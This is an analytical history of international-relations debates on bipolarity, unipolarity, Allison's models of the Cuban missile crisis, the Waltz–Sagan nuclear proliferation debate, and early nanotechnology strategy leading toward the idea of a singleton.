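Even the twentieth-century result gives Waltz only partial support, because concentration is not the same as bipolarity. The index rises whether one power or two pull ahead of the rest. Other researchers have used the top two powers' combined share of capability, which has the same defect. It is 80 per cent whether the two hold 40 per cent each or one holds 70 and the other 10.

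Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (1975) looked at alignments instead of capabilities, sorting all the states in the system into clusters according to their alliances. He counted the pairs of clusters with the same formula, *n*(*n* − 1)/2, that applies to pairs of powers. For the twentieth century, he found a correlation of 0.32 between the number of pairs and the amount of war in the next five years, and a correlation of 0.52 between a recent increase in the number of pairs and the amount of war. More clusters went with more war, the reverse of what Deutsch and Singer expected, though even the higher correlation accounts for only about 27 per cent of the variation in war.

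Wayman thought the debate had confused two kinds of bipolarity. A world can be bipolar because two states have most of the power, or because most states have joined one of two hostile blocs, and either condition can exist without the other. He illustrated the combinations with Europe since 1919.

| | Many alignments | Two hostile blocs |
|---|---|---|
| **Several comparable powers** | After the First World War, before Hitler | Second World War |
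| **Two dominant powers** | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

On this view, Waltz was right about power, because a superpower that does not depend on its allies can keep a local war from spreading. States with mixed loyalties are also less likely to become implacable enemies, so Deutsch and Singer were right about blocs. Waltz still disagreed with them about whether divided attention calms states or confuses them.

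To test this, Wayman measured power and blocs among the four to eight major powers about every five years from 1815 to 1965. He measured power by the concentration index and the share held by the top two. To measure blocs, he counted each group of powers joined by defence pacts as one pole and each unattached power as another, then divided the total by the number of major powers. If three of five powers were in a pact and two stood alone, there would be three poles and a score of 0.6. The measures of power and blocs were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.12 over the whole period.

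He called the system power-bipolar when the top two had more than half of the major powers' capabilities. By that rule, the system was multipolar 34 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the wars began in those years, so wars were no more frequent than under bipolarity. But three-quarters of the wars that began under multipolarity were large, including both world wars, while three-quarters of those that began under bipolarity were small. Moving the cut-off points shrinks this contrast somewhat.

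The results for blocs differed by century. In the twentieth, war declined after alliances became more varied, with a correlation of −0.56 between the changes in the two measures. In the nineteenth, more varied alliances tended to be followed by more war. Wayman suggested that states expecting war had left their blocs to keep their options open. In that case, the danger of war caused the change in alliances rather than resulting from it. He had no measure of hostility to check this.

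### Why the tests disagree

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey added up all the war in a period, whereas Wayman's result about power concerns how large a war became once it started. A period with many small wars could have a high total and still support his claim.

Wayman and Bueno de Mesquita disagree mostly because they count different states. Wayman pointed out that Finland and Mongolia formed their own cluster in 1960. Adding it to ten others raised the number of pairs of clusters from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would. Because new states were becoming independent, the 1950s were one of the four most multipolar decades in Bueno de Mesquita's data, but by Wayman's measure they were the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars. Wayman's choice of states is better for studying wars among great powers, since it is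 hard to see how an alignment between Finland and Mongolia could have made such a war more likely. When Charles Ostrom and John Aldrich revised the count to include only clusters with a major power, they concluded that the number of independent actors might not matter very much.

Wayman compared eight published measures of how far alliances had divided the world into blocs, and found that some moved in opposite directions. Haas had found that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars. This contradicted Wayman's own result, and he blamed Haas's finding on vague classification.

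Readings every five years from 1815 to 1965 give only 31 observations, and a different choice of measure could not have added many more. The two world wars also dominate any measure of the size of wars. None of Wayman's correlations accounted for as much as half of the variation in war, and he described his analysis as preliminary.

### One case, with nuclear weapons

The small number of observations is an even greater problem for the claim about bipolarity, because the Cold War is the only clear modern example. Wayman appears to have many more only because of how he defines bipolarity. He classed about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965, roughly a century, as power-bipolar. Only twenty of those years came after 1945, so most must come from periods when Europe had four or more great powers by the usual count. They can show whether wars were smaller when power was more concentrated,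 but not how two superpowers behave when no other state is near their size.

Athens and Sparta, the obvious ancient example, count against Waltz. They led the Greek world in the fifth century BC and fought a long, ruinous war. Wayman classed that system as multipolar because each side needed its allies. Athens could not let Corinth take the navy of Corcyra, a friendly island state, and Sparta could not do without Corinth's wealth. This fits Waltz's reasoning about allies. But if a system with two leading powers counts as bipolar only when neither needs allies, the definition builds in part of the explanation for peace and leaves fewer cases that could disprove it.

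Policymakers nevertheless draw lessons from the one modern case, the Cold War. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* describes a common American belief that a two-power contest with China is emerging and offers the best chance of success. It calls this belief questionable and traces it to the US victory in the Cold War. That victory is also poor evidence that the Cold War was safe.

The Cold War was also unusual because both great powers had nuclear weapons from 1949 onwards. Either bipolarity or the weapons could explain why they did not fight, and the four years of American monopoly are too short to separate the two effects. There may be other explanations as well. Russia and the United States had not fought a war with each other since 1789, even during long periods when there were several great powers and no nuclear weapons. On the other side of the debate, Deutsch and Singer said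 in a note that their argument left out any radical change in weapons, so the Cold War could not clearly refute it either.

By 1988 Waltz had largely accepted the objection. He found it hard to believe that bipolarity alone explained the long peace, given how deeply the two sides distrusted each other, and he named nuclear weapons as the other great force for peace. Without them, he thought, the superpowers would still have had good reason to be careful, because they remembered the Second World War and conventional weapons were becoming more destructive. But he noted that states had struggled to learn such lessons in the past. He put the probability of a major war between nuclear-armed states close to zero.

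Crediting nuclear weapons with the peace was awkward for neorealism, because in Waltz's terms they are a "unit-level" cause, a feature of states rather than of the system's structure. MacDonald, in *Saving Grace or Achilles Heel?*, argues that neorealists repeatedly rely on them to explain why great powers have not fought, even though the number of poles has changed. Waltz fairly replied that he had never expected structure to explain everything and that structural and unit-level causes work together.

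The reply preserves his general theory but weakens his case that two powers are safer than many. If nuclear-armed states hardly ever fight one another, five of them with secure forces should be nearly as safe from deliberate attack as two. The number of powers would still matter for accidents, because five powers form ten pairs rather than one. If each pair independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of an accidental war each year, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent with five powers and 0.1 per cent with two.

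## 1969–1995: whether states act as single rational actors

Most Cold War arguments about the number of great powers treated states as unitary rational actors, each with one consistent set of goals, that weigh their options and pick the best one. This assumption makes some causes of accidental war hard to see. Schelling allowed for false alarms from warning systems, but he still treated each government as one player deciding how to respond. From the late 1960s, some scholars argued that the assumption left out much of what governments actually do. Their main example was the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the period.

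### Three explanations of one blockade

In October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. After a week of secret discussion, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island, and six days later Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) gives three explanations for the choice of a blockade, each using a different model.

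In the rational actor model (Model I), the government is one decision-maker, and explaining an act means finding the goal it served best. The United States wanted the missiles out of Cuba without a nuclear war. If it did nothing, nobody would believe its warnings again, and if it appealed to the United Nations, the Soviets could finish the sites while the diplomats argued. In an invasion, American troops would have had to fight about 20,000 Soviet troops. An air strike would have killed Russians and might still have missed some of the missiles. A blockade was firmer than talk and less drastic than bombing. It left the next move to Khrushchev, who could avoid a clash by keeping his ships away. Any fighting would start at sea in the Caribbean, where the Americans were far stronger.

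In the organisational process model (Model II), a government is a loose collection of large organisations that follow standard procedures, and its leaders mostly choose among things these organisations already know how to do. Officials decided on 4 October to send a plane over western Cuba, but it did not take its pictures until 14 October, partly because the CIA and the Air Force were arguing over whose pilots should fly. Procedure also removed the option that most of Kennedy's advisers had first preferred, a "surgical" air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force drew up its target list from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and included airports and artillery. American manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", which seemed to rule out a small strike. Moving and reassembling one actually took six days, but nobody examined this carefully until after Kennedy had announced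 the blockade.

The governmental politics model (Model III) explains a decision as the result of bargaining among officials with different jobs, goals and amounts of influence. President Kennedy had publicly promised to act if offensive missiles appeared in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away. He therefore rejected Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's first argument, that it made little difference whether a missile came from Cuba or the Soviet Union. McNamara then argued for a blockade instead. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, who compared a surprise air strike to Pearl Harbor, and the president's aide Theodore Sorensen sided with McNamara. The president trusted these three more than the people who wanted to bomb. Robert Kennedy later said that if any of six of the fourteen people involved had been president, the world might have been blown up.

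The three models have different implications for deterrence. Under Model I, a state that can retaliate after a first strike is safe from a rational enemy. Under Model II, as Allison pointed out, missile crews carry out a nuclear attack, so its probability depends heavily on who can give the order, what the crews have practised and what happens automatically when forces go on alert. He argued that the Russian army in 1914 could mobilise fully or not at all, and that the Tsar did not understand that full mobilisation meant war. Under Model III, a government may attack even though it has good reason to expect defeat. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, predicted up to a year of victories and had no confidence in the outcome of a longer war.

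### How well the three accounts have lasted

In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Morgan (2023) writes that early accounts praised American crisis management as brilliant, but historians have since come to see the crisis as a dangerous draw that owed a good deal to miscalculation, late compromise and luck.

The compromise that ended the Cuban missile crisis is hard to explain with Model I, which treats the state as a single rational actor. Allison's Model I explanation gave good reasons why Kennedy would not trade American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. Concessions during the crisis might invite further demands, and they would confirm European suspicions that Washington would sacrifice its allies. But Kennedy privately agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *25 years after blink* (1987) recounts. A skilled analyst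 can find a convincing purpose for almost any decision, including one the government did not stick to.

Some of the evidence for Model II has held up better. Allison suspected that the Navy had not moved its blockade line closer to Cuba when Kennedy ordered it to. The Navy Department Library's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba, 1962* records Soviet ships still stopping at the 500-mile line on 31 October, a week after the blockade began. This fits his suspicion but does not prove that the Navy defied an order.

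He also repeated the story that Soviet ships stopped in front of the blockade on 24 October, when the Secretary of State said the other side had "just blinked". The National Security Archive's *Week 1* (2008) cites a reconstruction by the Navy and the CIA, according to which the ships had turned around the day before. Khrushchev had evidently reacted within hours to Kennedy's announcement, much as a single decision-maker would. But the Americans had only inconclusive reports of the turnaround, so they spent a day preparing to intercept ships that had already turned back.

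The mistake about mobile missiles may have been fortunate. According to the Navy Department Library, all 36 nuclear warheads for the Soviet medium-range missiles were already in Cuba when the blockade began. If the Air Force had offered Kennedy the small strike he wanted, he might have ordered it, and a missile that survived could have had a warhead available.

Other critics accepted Allison's facts but disputed his logic. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, argued that his rational actor model was too simple for a fair comparison with his other models. It left out uncertainty and didn't adequately account for how the other side would respond. In their example game, the Soviet Union decides whether to put missiles in Cuba and the United States decides how closely to look. The Americans get 1 if they look closely and the missiles are there, −1 if they look closely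 and there are none, −1 if they look casually and miss them, and 2 if they look casually and there are none. The Soviets want to install missiles only if the Americans aren't looking closely.

Whatever the two sides choose, one of them would do better by changing, so each has to keep the other guessing. Let *y* be the probability that the Soviets install missiles. A close look is then worth *y* − (1 − *y*) = 2*y* − 1 to the Americans, and a casual look is worth −*y* + 2(1 − *y*) = 2 − 3*y*. The Americans have no reason to prefer either when

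2*y* − 1 = 2 − 3*y*, that is, when *y* = 0.6.

If the Soviets were any more or less likely to install missiles, the Americans would settle on one kind of inspection, which the Soviets could exploit. Two perfectly rational governments can therefore surprise each other, so the American surprise in October 1962 does not by itself show that either was irrational.

Bendor and Hammond also doubted that there had been much bargaining. Kennedy had appointed most of these officials and could dismiss them, and they may have shared his goals while disagreeing about what would work. On Allison's own evidence, the president seems to have made the decision himself. This is a serious objection to Model III as an account of the blockade, because a president who listens to his advisers and then decides is close to a single actor.

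They objected to Model II on the grounds that simple rules need not produce simple or stupid behaviour. Chess has only six kinds of piece but an enormous number of possible games. Organisations also let people with limited time and knowledge do things that none of them could do alone. Without military routines, for example, there would have been no photographs of Cuba. This correction is useful, though Allison's main point still holds. Kennedy could choose a blockade, but he could not see for himself what was happening at sea or personally control every ship and missile crew.

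### Waltz's defence from competition

Allison had set aside theories of the international system because he thought they had explained few events of any interest. Waltz's neorealism was such a theory, and it assumed less about states than its critics sometimes supposed. In his 1988 article, Waltz assumed "for the purpose of developing a theory" that states are "unitary actors wanting at least to survive", without claiming that real governments are unitary.

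Waltz borrowed the approach from economics. An economist can predict that competition will push prices down without knowing how each company's board makes decisions. He argued that a theory of international politics can likewise describe the pressures on states without a theory of how each one makes foreign policy.

*Theory of International Politics* had already explained why the pressures should matter even if many governments are foolish. One reason was competition, in which states must copy those that do well or fall behind. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, other European powers adopted much of its system of trained reserves and professional staff officers. The other reason was socialisation, by which states learn to behave as the rest do. Waltz's example was the Bolsheviks, who came to power in Russia scorning ordinary diplomacy. Trotsky expected to issue a few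 revolutionary proclamations and then close the foreign ministry. By 1922 the new state needed help from others, and Lenin was advising his foreign minister to avoid big words at an international conference.

This is a good defence of a claim about long-run tendencies. It does not require every state to be rational, only that some find policies that work and others notice. But competition can only sort good policies from bad ones if there are enough trials, people can tell from the results which policies were at fault, and somebody is still able to learn from the failures. Markets usually meet these conditions, since thousands of companies can fail without ending the market.

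States meet these conditions less well. There are only a few great powers, and they may go decades without a major war. Waltz noted that states rarely die, and said he would bet on states, perhaps even Uganda, to outlast companies such as Ford and IBM. Elimination can therefore do little to remove poor strategies, and most improvement must come from survivors who learn. France lost to Prussia, remained a great power and reformed its army, but a full nuclear exchange might leave neither side able to do the same. The defence is therefore weakest for contests that may happen only once. This limit also matters when AI strategists treat states or companies as single actors.

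Even between wars, outside pressure can be too weak to overcome domestic politics. In 2000, Waltz cited the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who said that his party would have lost the next election if he had called for rearmament against Germany in 1935. In 1988, Waltz had also admitted he was puzzled that the superpowers kept building weapons after both could retaliate after any attack, when more weapons no longer made them more secure. He thought the explanation could be found only within the United States and the Soviet Union. Allison had already offered part of the explanation, which was that each armed service and design bureau wanted its own weapons.

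### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

Whether states act as single actors became a practical question when Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might do more good than harm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, disagreed, and in 1995 they published their debate as *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*.

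Waltz held that a country fighting with conventional weapons can sensibly attack if it will probably win, but that a country facing nuclear weapons must be certain of success. Suppose a small state has ten nuclear missiles and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The probability that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and the attacker could then lose a city. Few leaders would accept that risk for a piece of territory. New nuclear states would therefore not need large forces to deter attack, and their neighbours would not need unusually wise leaders to see the danger.

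Sagan accepted that such a balance might deter a rational government, but he doubted that military organisations would reliably create that balance. Officers tend to think war likely and to value the offensive, so they may favour attacking a rival before its bomb is ready. In 1954, for example, a study group working for the American Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested considering whether to bring on a war with the Soviet Union before it became much stronger. President Eisenhower rejected the idea. His decision supports Waltz in the American case, but some new nuclear states might be run by generals, with no civilian leader to overrule them.

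Sagan also argued that armed forces do not automatically build weapons that can survive an attack. Many American air force officers preferred buying more bombers to protecting the ones they had, and naval leaders were at first reluctant to pay for missile submarines. Civilians had to push for both the protection and the submarines. In Waltz's theory, competition should correct such habits, but a state in a nuclear crisis may not have time to wait for that correction.

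### A bear and a training tape

The evidence on accidents came largely from Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of the American nuclear forces, which were probably among the best equipped and most experienced in the world.

Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. The fighters might have fired on American bombers that were in the air because of the crisis,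 though they could not have bombed the Soviet Union.

The second case was a false warning of a full-scale attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters, the Pentagon and two other command posts showed large numbers of Soviet missiles on their way. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and after about six minutes concluded that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. The military then built a separate site for testing, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false warning.

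Waltz could point out that none of these events led to war and that in each case people checked before acting. He also argued that the small arsenals of new nuclear states would be easier to control than the huge American one. Sagan answered that a state building a bomb in secret may skimp on safety devices and testing. Neighbouring states might also have only a few minutes to check a warning.

Backup systems help only to the extent that they fail independently. Bendor and Hammond noted that when the Navy developed its Polaris submarine missile, it set several teams to work separately on a key component. If each of four teams has an even chance of success, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. In 1979 four command posts showed the same false attack because they relied on the same computer system, so their agreement was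 little evidence that the attack was real. Data from satellites and radars, which the error had not affected, showed that it was false.

Backups can also create risks. A state that adds ways to send a launch order, so that an enemy cannot block them all, also adds ways for a mistaken order to get through.

The peaceful outcome of the Cold War cannot settle the debate. If the risk of accidental nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years would still have been about two in three (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). A government could keep dangerous procedures for decades and mistake its luck for proof that they were safe. False alarms come closest to the survivable failures that Waltz's theory of competition depends on, but organisations often keep them secret, so a new nuclear state may repeat mistakes that older ones have already made.

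## 1990–2026: whether a world with one superpower is stable and lasting

The Cold War ended without a nuclear war. In 1989 the Soviet Union gave up control of its client states in Eastern Europe, and at the end of 1991 it dissolved. Scholars had spent decades comparing a world of two great powers with a world of many, but few had thought about a world with one. They now had to ask how long such a world would last and whether it would be peaceful.

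### The collapse that neorealists missed

Neorealists had explained why the superpowers did not fight each other, but they had not expected one of them to renounce its empire, as Moscow did. Lebow (1994) made this the centre of his criticism in *The long peace, the end of the cold war*. He argued that theories of the international system covered the long peace and the world that came after it, but not the transition between them. Realists who looked inside the Soviet state for an explanation found one only afterwards.

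Waltz did not accept that he had been wrong. In 1988 he had written that the Cold War would last as long as the bipolar structure did, and in 2000 he claimed that it had ended "exactly as structural realism led one to expect". But the Soviet Union let Eastern Europe go two years before it ceased to exist, so the Cold War ended before the bipolar structure did. Waltz's own earlier view also contradicts his claim. According to a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), he argued in 1993 that "bipolarity endures, but in an altered state", which would mean that bipolarity had outlasted the Cold War.

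His better reply was that the old party officials who began the Soviet reforms were trying to repair the economy so that their country could keep its position, which is how a state under competitive pressure should behave. But this explains why Moscow wanted change, not why it retreated. Leonid Brezhnev also faced a slowing economy in the 1970s, and he did not retreat. A declining power may even be tempted to start a preventive war. Nuclear weapons probably made the difference, since they ruled out such a war and made it safer to give up a buffer of client states, but neorealists were again relying on a cause outside the system's structure.

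Lebow listed 26 countries, mostly rich democracies, that he thought formed a community whose members had escaped the insecurity of anarchy. Waltz doubted that democracy alone could keep such a peace. He noted that Britain and France had avoided war over Fashoda in Sudan in 1898 while Germany watched, and that American leadership had restrained rivalries within Western Europe after 1945. American troops have stayed in Europe ever since, so nobody has tested whether the peace would hold without them.

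### The unipolar moment

The columnist Charles Krauthammer named the new period in *The Unipolar Moment* (Krauthammer, 1990), before the Soviet Union dissolved. He adapted the essay from a lecture he had given seven weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. He thought the Gulf crisis had already refuted most commentators, who expected power to pass to Japan, Germany or a united Europe, because Japan and Germany had kept out of sight since the first shots. He argued that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter. He regarded the United Nations coalition against Iraq as American action presented as multilateral.

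Krauthammer expected great powers equal to the United States to appear in "perhaps another generation or so". He thought the unipolar moment might last one decade if Americans ruined their economy, and otherwise perhaps three or four. The historian Paul Kennedy had warned that great powers exhaust themselves through commitments abroad, but Krauthammer saw the danger at home, in debt, low savings and poor schools. Defence took 5.4 per cent of national income in 1990, compared with almost twice that share under President John F. Kennedy. He did admit it was embarrassing that American cabinet secretaries were flying around the world asking allies to help pay for the Gulf deployment.

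### What the Gulf War seemed to prove

In early 1991 the American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in a ground campaign of 100 hours. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but the coalition lost only a few hundred people. Its use of stealth aircraft, guided bombs and satellite navigation suggested that a technically superior force could destroy a large, older one quickly and with few losses. American officers called this a revolution in military affairs, and according to The Sunday Guardian, China watched closely and adopted the idea for its own forces. French leaders began to warn of the American "hyperpower". Later writers on technology also used the war as a precedent. Mark Gubrud did so in his work on nanotechnology and security, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of an "eternal 1991".

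Scholars disagreed about how much the technology had contributed to the victory. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that it produced such a lopsided result only because Iraq also made mistakes, such as preparing its positions badly, that skilled coalition troops could exploit. On this view, the same weapons would have achieved much less against a competent army. Conditions were also unusually favorable to the coalition. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union supported American diplomacy against it, and it let the coalition assemble in Saudi Arabia for months before the fighting.

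Victory in the 1991 Gulf War did not give the United States control of Iraq. Saddam Hussein stayed in power until 2003, when American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks and then fought on in the country for years. Technical superiority was very good at destroying an army in the open but much less useful for governing Iraqis, a limit similar to the one the United States had met during its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

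A rival does not have to match the leader's best equipment. *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, included the argument that a country needs only enough "good enough" technology to influence major decisions. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and is now a major producer of chips. Even if the United States keeps its lead in quality, that lead might not decide a war with China.

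### Would anyone balance the United States?

Neorealists expected the sole superpower to provoke resistance. John Mearsheimer, another leading neorealist, initially focused on Europe, warning in *Back to the Future* (1990) that if the superpowers withdrew, Europe would again have several great powers and a greater risk of war. He even argued, in a passage Lebow quotes, that the West had an interest in "the continuation of the Cold War confrontation".

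Christopher Layne's *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) applied similar reasoning to the whole world and predicted that new great powers would rise. A draft Pentagon planning document, leaked in March 1992, had proposed to prevent this by discouraging other advanced industrial countries from challenging American leadership or even seeking a larger regional role. The Pentagon removed this language from later drafts, but Layne thought the leaked version showed what officials really believed.

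Waltz called unipolarity the least durable arrangement of power, for two reasons. A dominant state weakens itself by taking on too many tasks abroad. Even if it shows restraint, some weaker states will balance against it as a precaution. In 2000 he expected the next great powers to be the European Union or a German-led coalition, China, Japan and, much later, Russia.

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, answered that the gap in power was too wide for other states to balance against the United States. A coalition is a poor substitute for a single strong state, because its members must trust one another and each would rather leave the effort to the others. Suppose a leading state has 50 units of power and five others have 11 each. The five have 55 together but any four have only 44, so all five must join to outweigh the leader. If each independently has an 80 per cent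 chance of joining, the chance that all five do is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Against a leader with 30 units, any three would be enough, and the chance of a large enough coalition rises to about 94 per cent.

The real figures were closer to the first case. The United States accounted for close to half of the world's defence spending, so a coalition to match it would have needed almost every other country, including the allies it protected. Geography also made such a coalition less likely. Earlier coalitions had formed against France, Germany and the Soviet Union, whose neighbours on the same landmass feared them. Two oceans separate the United States from the other major powers, and a Chinese or Russian military build-up alarms its neighbours before it alarms Americans.

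Wohlforth also thought this world would be peaceful, because no other state could hope to win a contest for leadership and the United States had the means and motive to calm quarrels among the other major powers. He thought the main danger was that Americans would lose interest and withdraw from this role.

### The wars of a sole superpower

For twelve years, Wohlforth's critics mostly argued that unipolarity would soon end, and hardly anyone challenged his claim that it was peaceful. Monteiro did so in 2011, pointing out that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of American history but contained more than a quarter of the country's years at war.

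He compared the three kinds of system by counting great-power years, in which one great power existing for one year counts as one.

| | Multipolar, 1816–1945 | Bipolar, 1946–1989 | Unipolar, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of these, at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |

Wohlforth's point that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one is true by definition, and it leaves out every other kind of war. In a bipolar world a small state in trouble with one superpower can look to the other for protection, but in a unipolar world it has no such sponsor. It may give in or try to protect itself, above all by building nuclear weapons, and the United States may then attack to stop it. This can happen even if the United States wants only to preserve existing borders and alliances, because a small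 hostile state cannot be sure of that. In 2002 President George W. Bush called Iraq, Iran and North Korea an "axis of evil", and a year later the United States invaded Iraq. Waltz thought that Iran and North Korea had drawn the obvious conclusion that a nuclear deterrent was valuable.

The sole great power could instead withdraw from other regions and end its alliances. Monteiro expected this to keep it out of wars but leave other states freer to fight one another. He thought a partial withdrawal would combine the drawbacks of staying and leaving, because small states could not rely on the great power to stay out. He could not test these predictions because the United States had not withdrawn.

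Monteiro's mechanism is plausible, but his percentages support it only weakly. Eleven of the 13 war years fall between 2001 and 2011, so most of the result comes from one country's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, complained that Monteiro had neglected domestic politics in explaining whom the sole power attacks, and the invasion of Iraq is hard to understand without it. The Cold War figure also combines two countries. The United States fought in Korea in four calendar years and in Vietnam in nine, which is about 30 per cent of the 44 bipolar years. For the United States alone, the share of years at war therefore rose from about 30 to 59 per cent, a large increase but much smaller than the table suggests. Monteiro acknowledged that the period was too short for a systematic test, and that some scholars thought its wars less deadly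 than earlier ones.

Events since 2011 have mostly supported his argument. If the war in Afghanistan counts until the American withdrawal in 2021, the United States was at war in 23 of the 32 years from 1990, or 72 per cent. In June 2025 it bombed three nuclear sites in Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, while North Korea, which has several, has escaped attack.

### How the predictions have fared

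| Prediction | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Krauthammer, 1990: equals of the United States in about a generation, with unipolarity lasting perhaps three or four decades | Still disputed after 36 years; China is the only serious candidate |
| Mearsheimer, 1990: a more dangerous Europe if the superpowers left | Untested, because American forces stayed |
| Waltz, 1993: Japan and Germany would become normal great powers | Neither has |
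| Wohlforth, 1999: no state able to rival the United States in any basic element of power "for many decades" | Correct for global military reach, doubtful for economic size |
| Waltz, 2000: Japan would shed its inhibitions about nuclear weapons | It still has none |
| Waltz, 2000: China could grow at 7 to 9 per cent a year for another decade and would become a great power | Correct on growth; most scholars would now accept the rest |

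Waltz's forecasts were poor for almost every country except China. In 2000 he considered Japan closer to great-power status than China, and wrote that multipolarity was "developing before our eyes". In *American Primacy in Perspective*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2002) described a decade in which Japan had stagnated and Russia had declined further. Waltz's defence was that theory can predict that a new balance will form but not when. A prediction without a date is very hard to refute, and so is his account of NATO. Realists had expected the alliance to end with the Cold War. When it grew instead, Waltz said they had underestimated "America's folly" rather than misunderstood international politics.

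Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, conceded that no new great power had yet appeared to balance the United States militarily. He argued that second-rank states were resisting in quieter ways, including "leash-slipping", which means building up their own forces to depend less on Washington. This is a fair description of some European policy, but if every attempt at independence counts as balancing, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

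Wohlforth was right that no coalition would form against the United States. China's growth reduced the American lead, and this growth needed no allies and for many years alarmed few people. Wohlforth had considered that uneven growth could end unipolarity, but thought it unlikely to change the structure soon. However, China grew rich largely by trading with the countries it might later compete with.

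### One pole or two

Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, still put the United States "safely above China and far, far above every other country". They conceded that its lead had shrunk but saw little of the balancing that had marked earlier periods with two or more great powers. A reply, the University of Maryland's *The End of the American Era*, accepted that the United States was the strongest state but denied that this made the world unipolar. The United States had also been the strongest state throughout the Cold War, when it was not the only pole.

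In February 2026, the Indian foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan renewed the argument that the world has only one pole. In *The Multipolar Delusion*, Mohan (2026) says a pole must be able to project force worldwide, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the whole system. Only the United States qualifies by these criteria. It spent around $1 trillion on defence in 2025, more than the next several powers combined. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of the American economy, and it has roughly tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020, but it lacks the bases and alliances to fight far from home, and few countries use its currency.

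Mohan also cites how little resistance President Trump met. When the United States imposed tariffs on nearly every country in April 2025, the European Union gave in and Japan agreed to invest $550 billion in America. When American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, China and Russia only protested. Mohan even thinks talk of multipolarity has helped Washington by giving it an excuse to drop its responsibilities while keeping its power.

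Lind (2025), in *The Multipolar Mirage*, agrees with him that the world is not multipolar but counts two great powers, America and China. Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* also counts two. India was the world's third-largest military spender in 2021, but its budget was only a quarter of China's.

Counting two poles is more consistent with how scholars counted during the Cold War. Mohan says there has been one pole for 35 years, which implies that the Soviet Union was another before that. Yet the Soviet Union was a much weaker economic rival than China is and would have failed much of his test. Its economy was further behind the American one than China's is now, foreigners had little use for the rouble, and it played a small part in world trade. It was a stronger military rival than China is, since it matched American nuclear forces from the 1970s and kept a huge army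 within reach of Western Europe.

China has also begun to act like a rival. It was the only major economy to retaliate against the 2025 tariffs, and it got the United States to negotiate by restricting exports of rare-earth elements, which American manufacturers need. Mohan sees this as growing leverage but not a challenge, because China could not make the United States lift its restrictions on advanced chips. Under Monteiro's stricter definition of unipolarity, competition alone would end it, even if China did not win.

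## 1986–2006: how nanotechnology strategy led to the idea of a singleton

While political scientists argued about how long American primacy would last, a small group of writers on future technology asked whether nanotechnology could put a single power ahead for good. At the time, the term meant building things atom by atom with machines the size of molecules. Bostrom drew on their work when he wrote about the singleton, and most of the steps from their work to his are documented in print.

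### Drexler's leading force

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler started the discussion in 1986 with *Engines of Creation*, which described "assemblers", molecular machines that could position atoms according to a program. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they build proteins from instructions in RNA. An assembler could build almost anything, including another assembler, and this ability to copy itself made it important for war.

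Suppose two hostile countries have assemblers that copy themselves every fifteen minutes, and one country starts an hour after the other. The second country is four doublings behind, so until raw materials run short it has one-sixteenth as many assemblers. If it starts three hours late, it has less than one four-thousandth as many. Drexler therefore thought that a state with assemblers could build a decisive military force very quickly. He thought the same of a state with AI that could improve AI, since automated engineers might work a million times faster than human ones. The United States had no comparable technology during its atomic monopoly.

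Drexler called whoever developed nanotechnology first "the leading force", and expected a government or group of governments to control this force. He thought it would probably gain "a temporary but overwhelming military advantage". If it was unsure how an arms race would end, it would probably use that advantage to stop its opponents from catching up.

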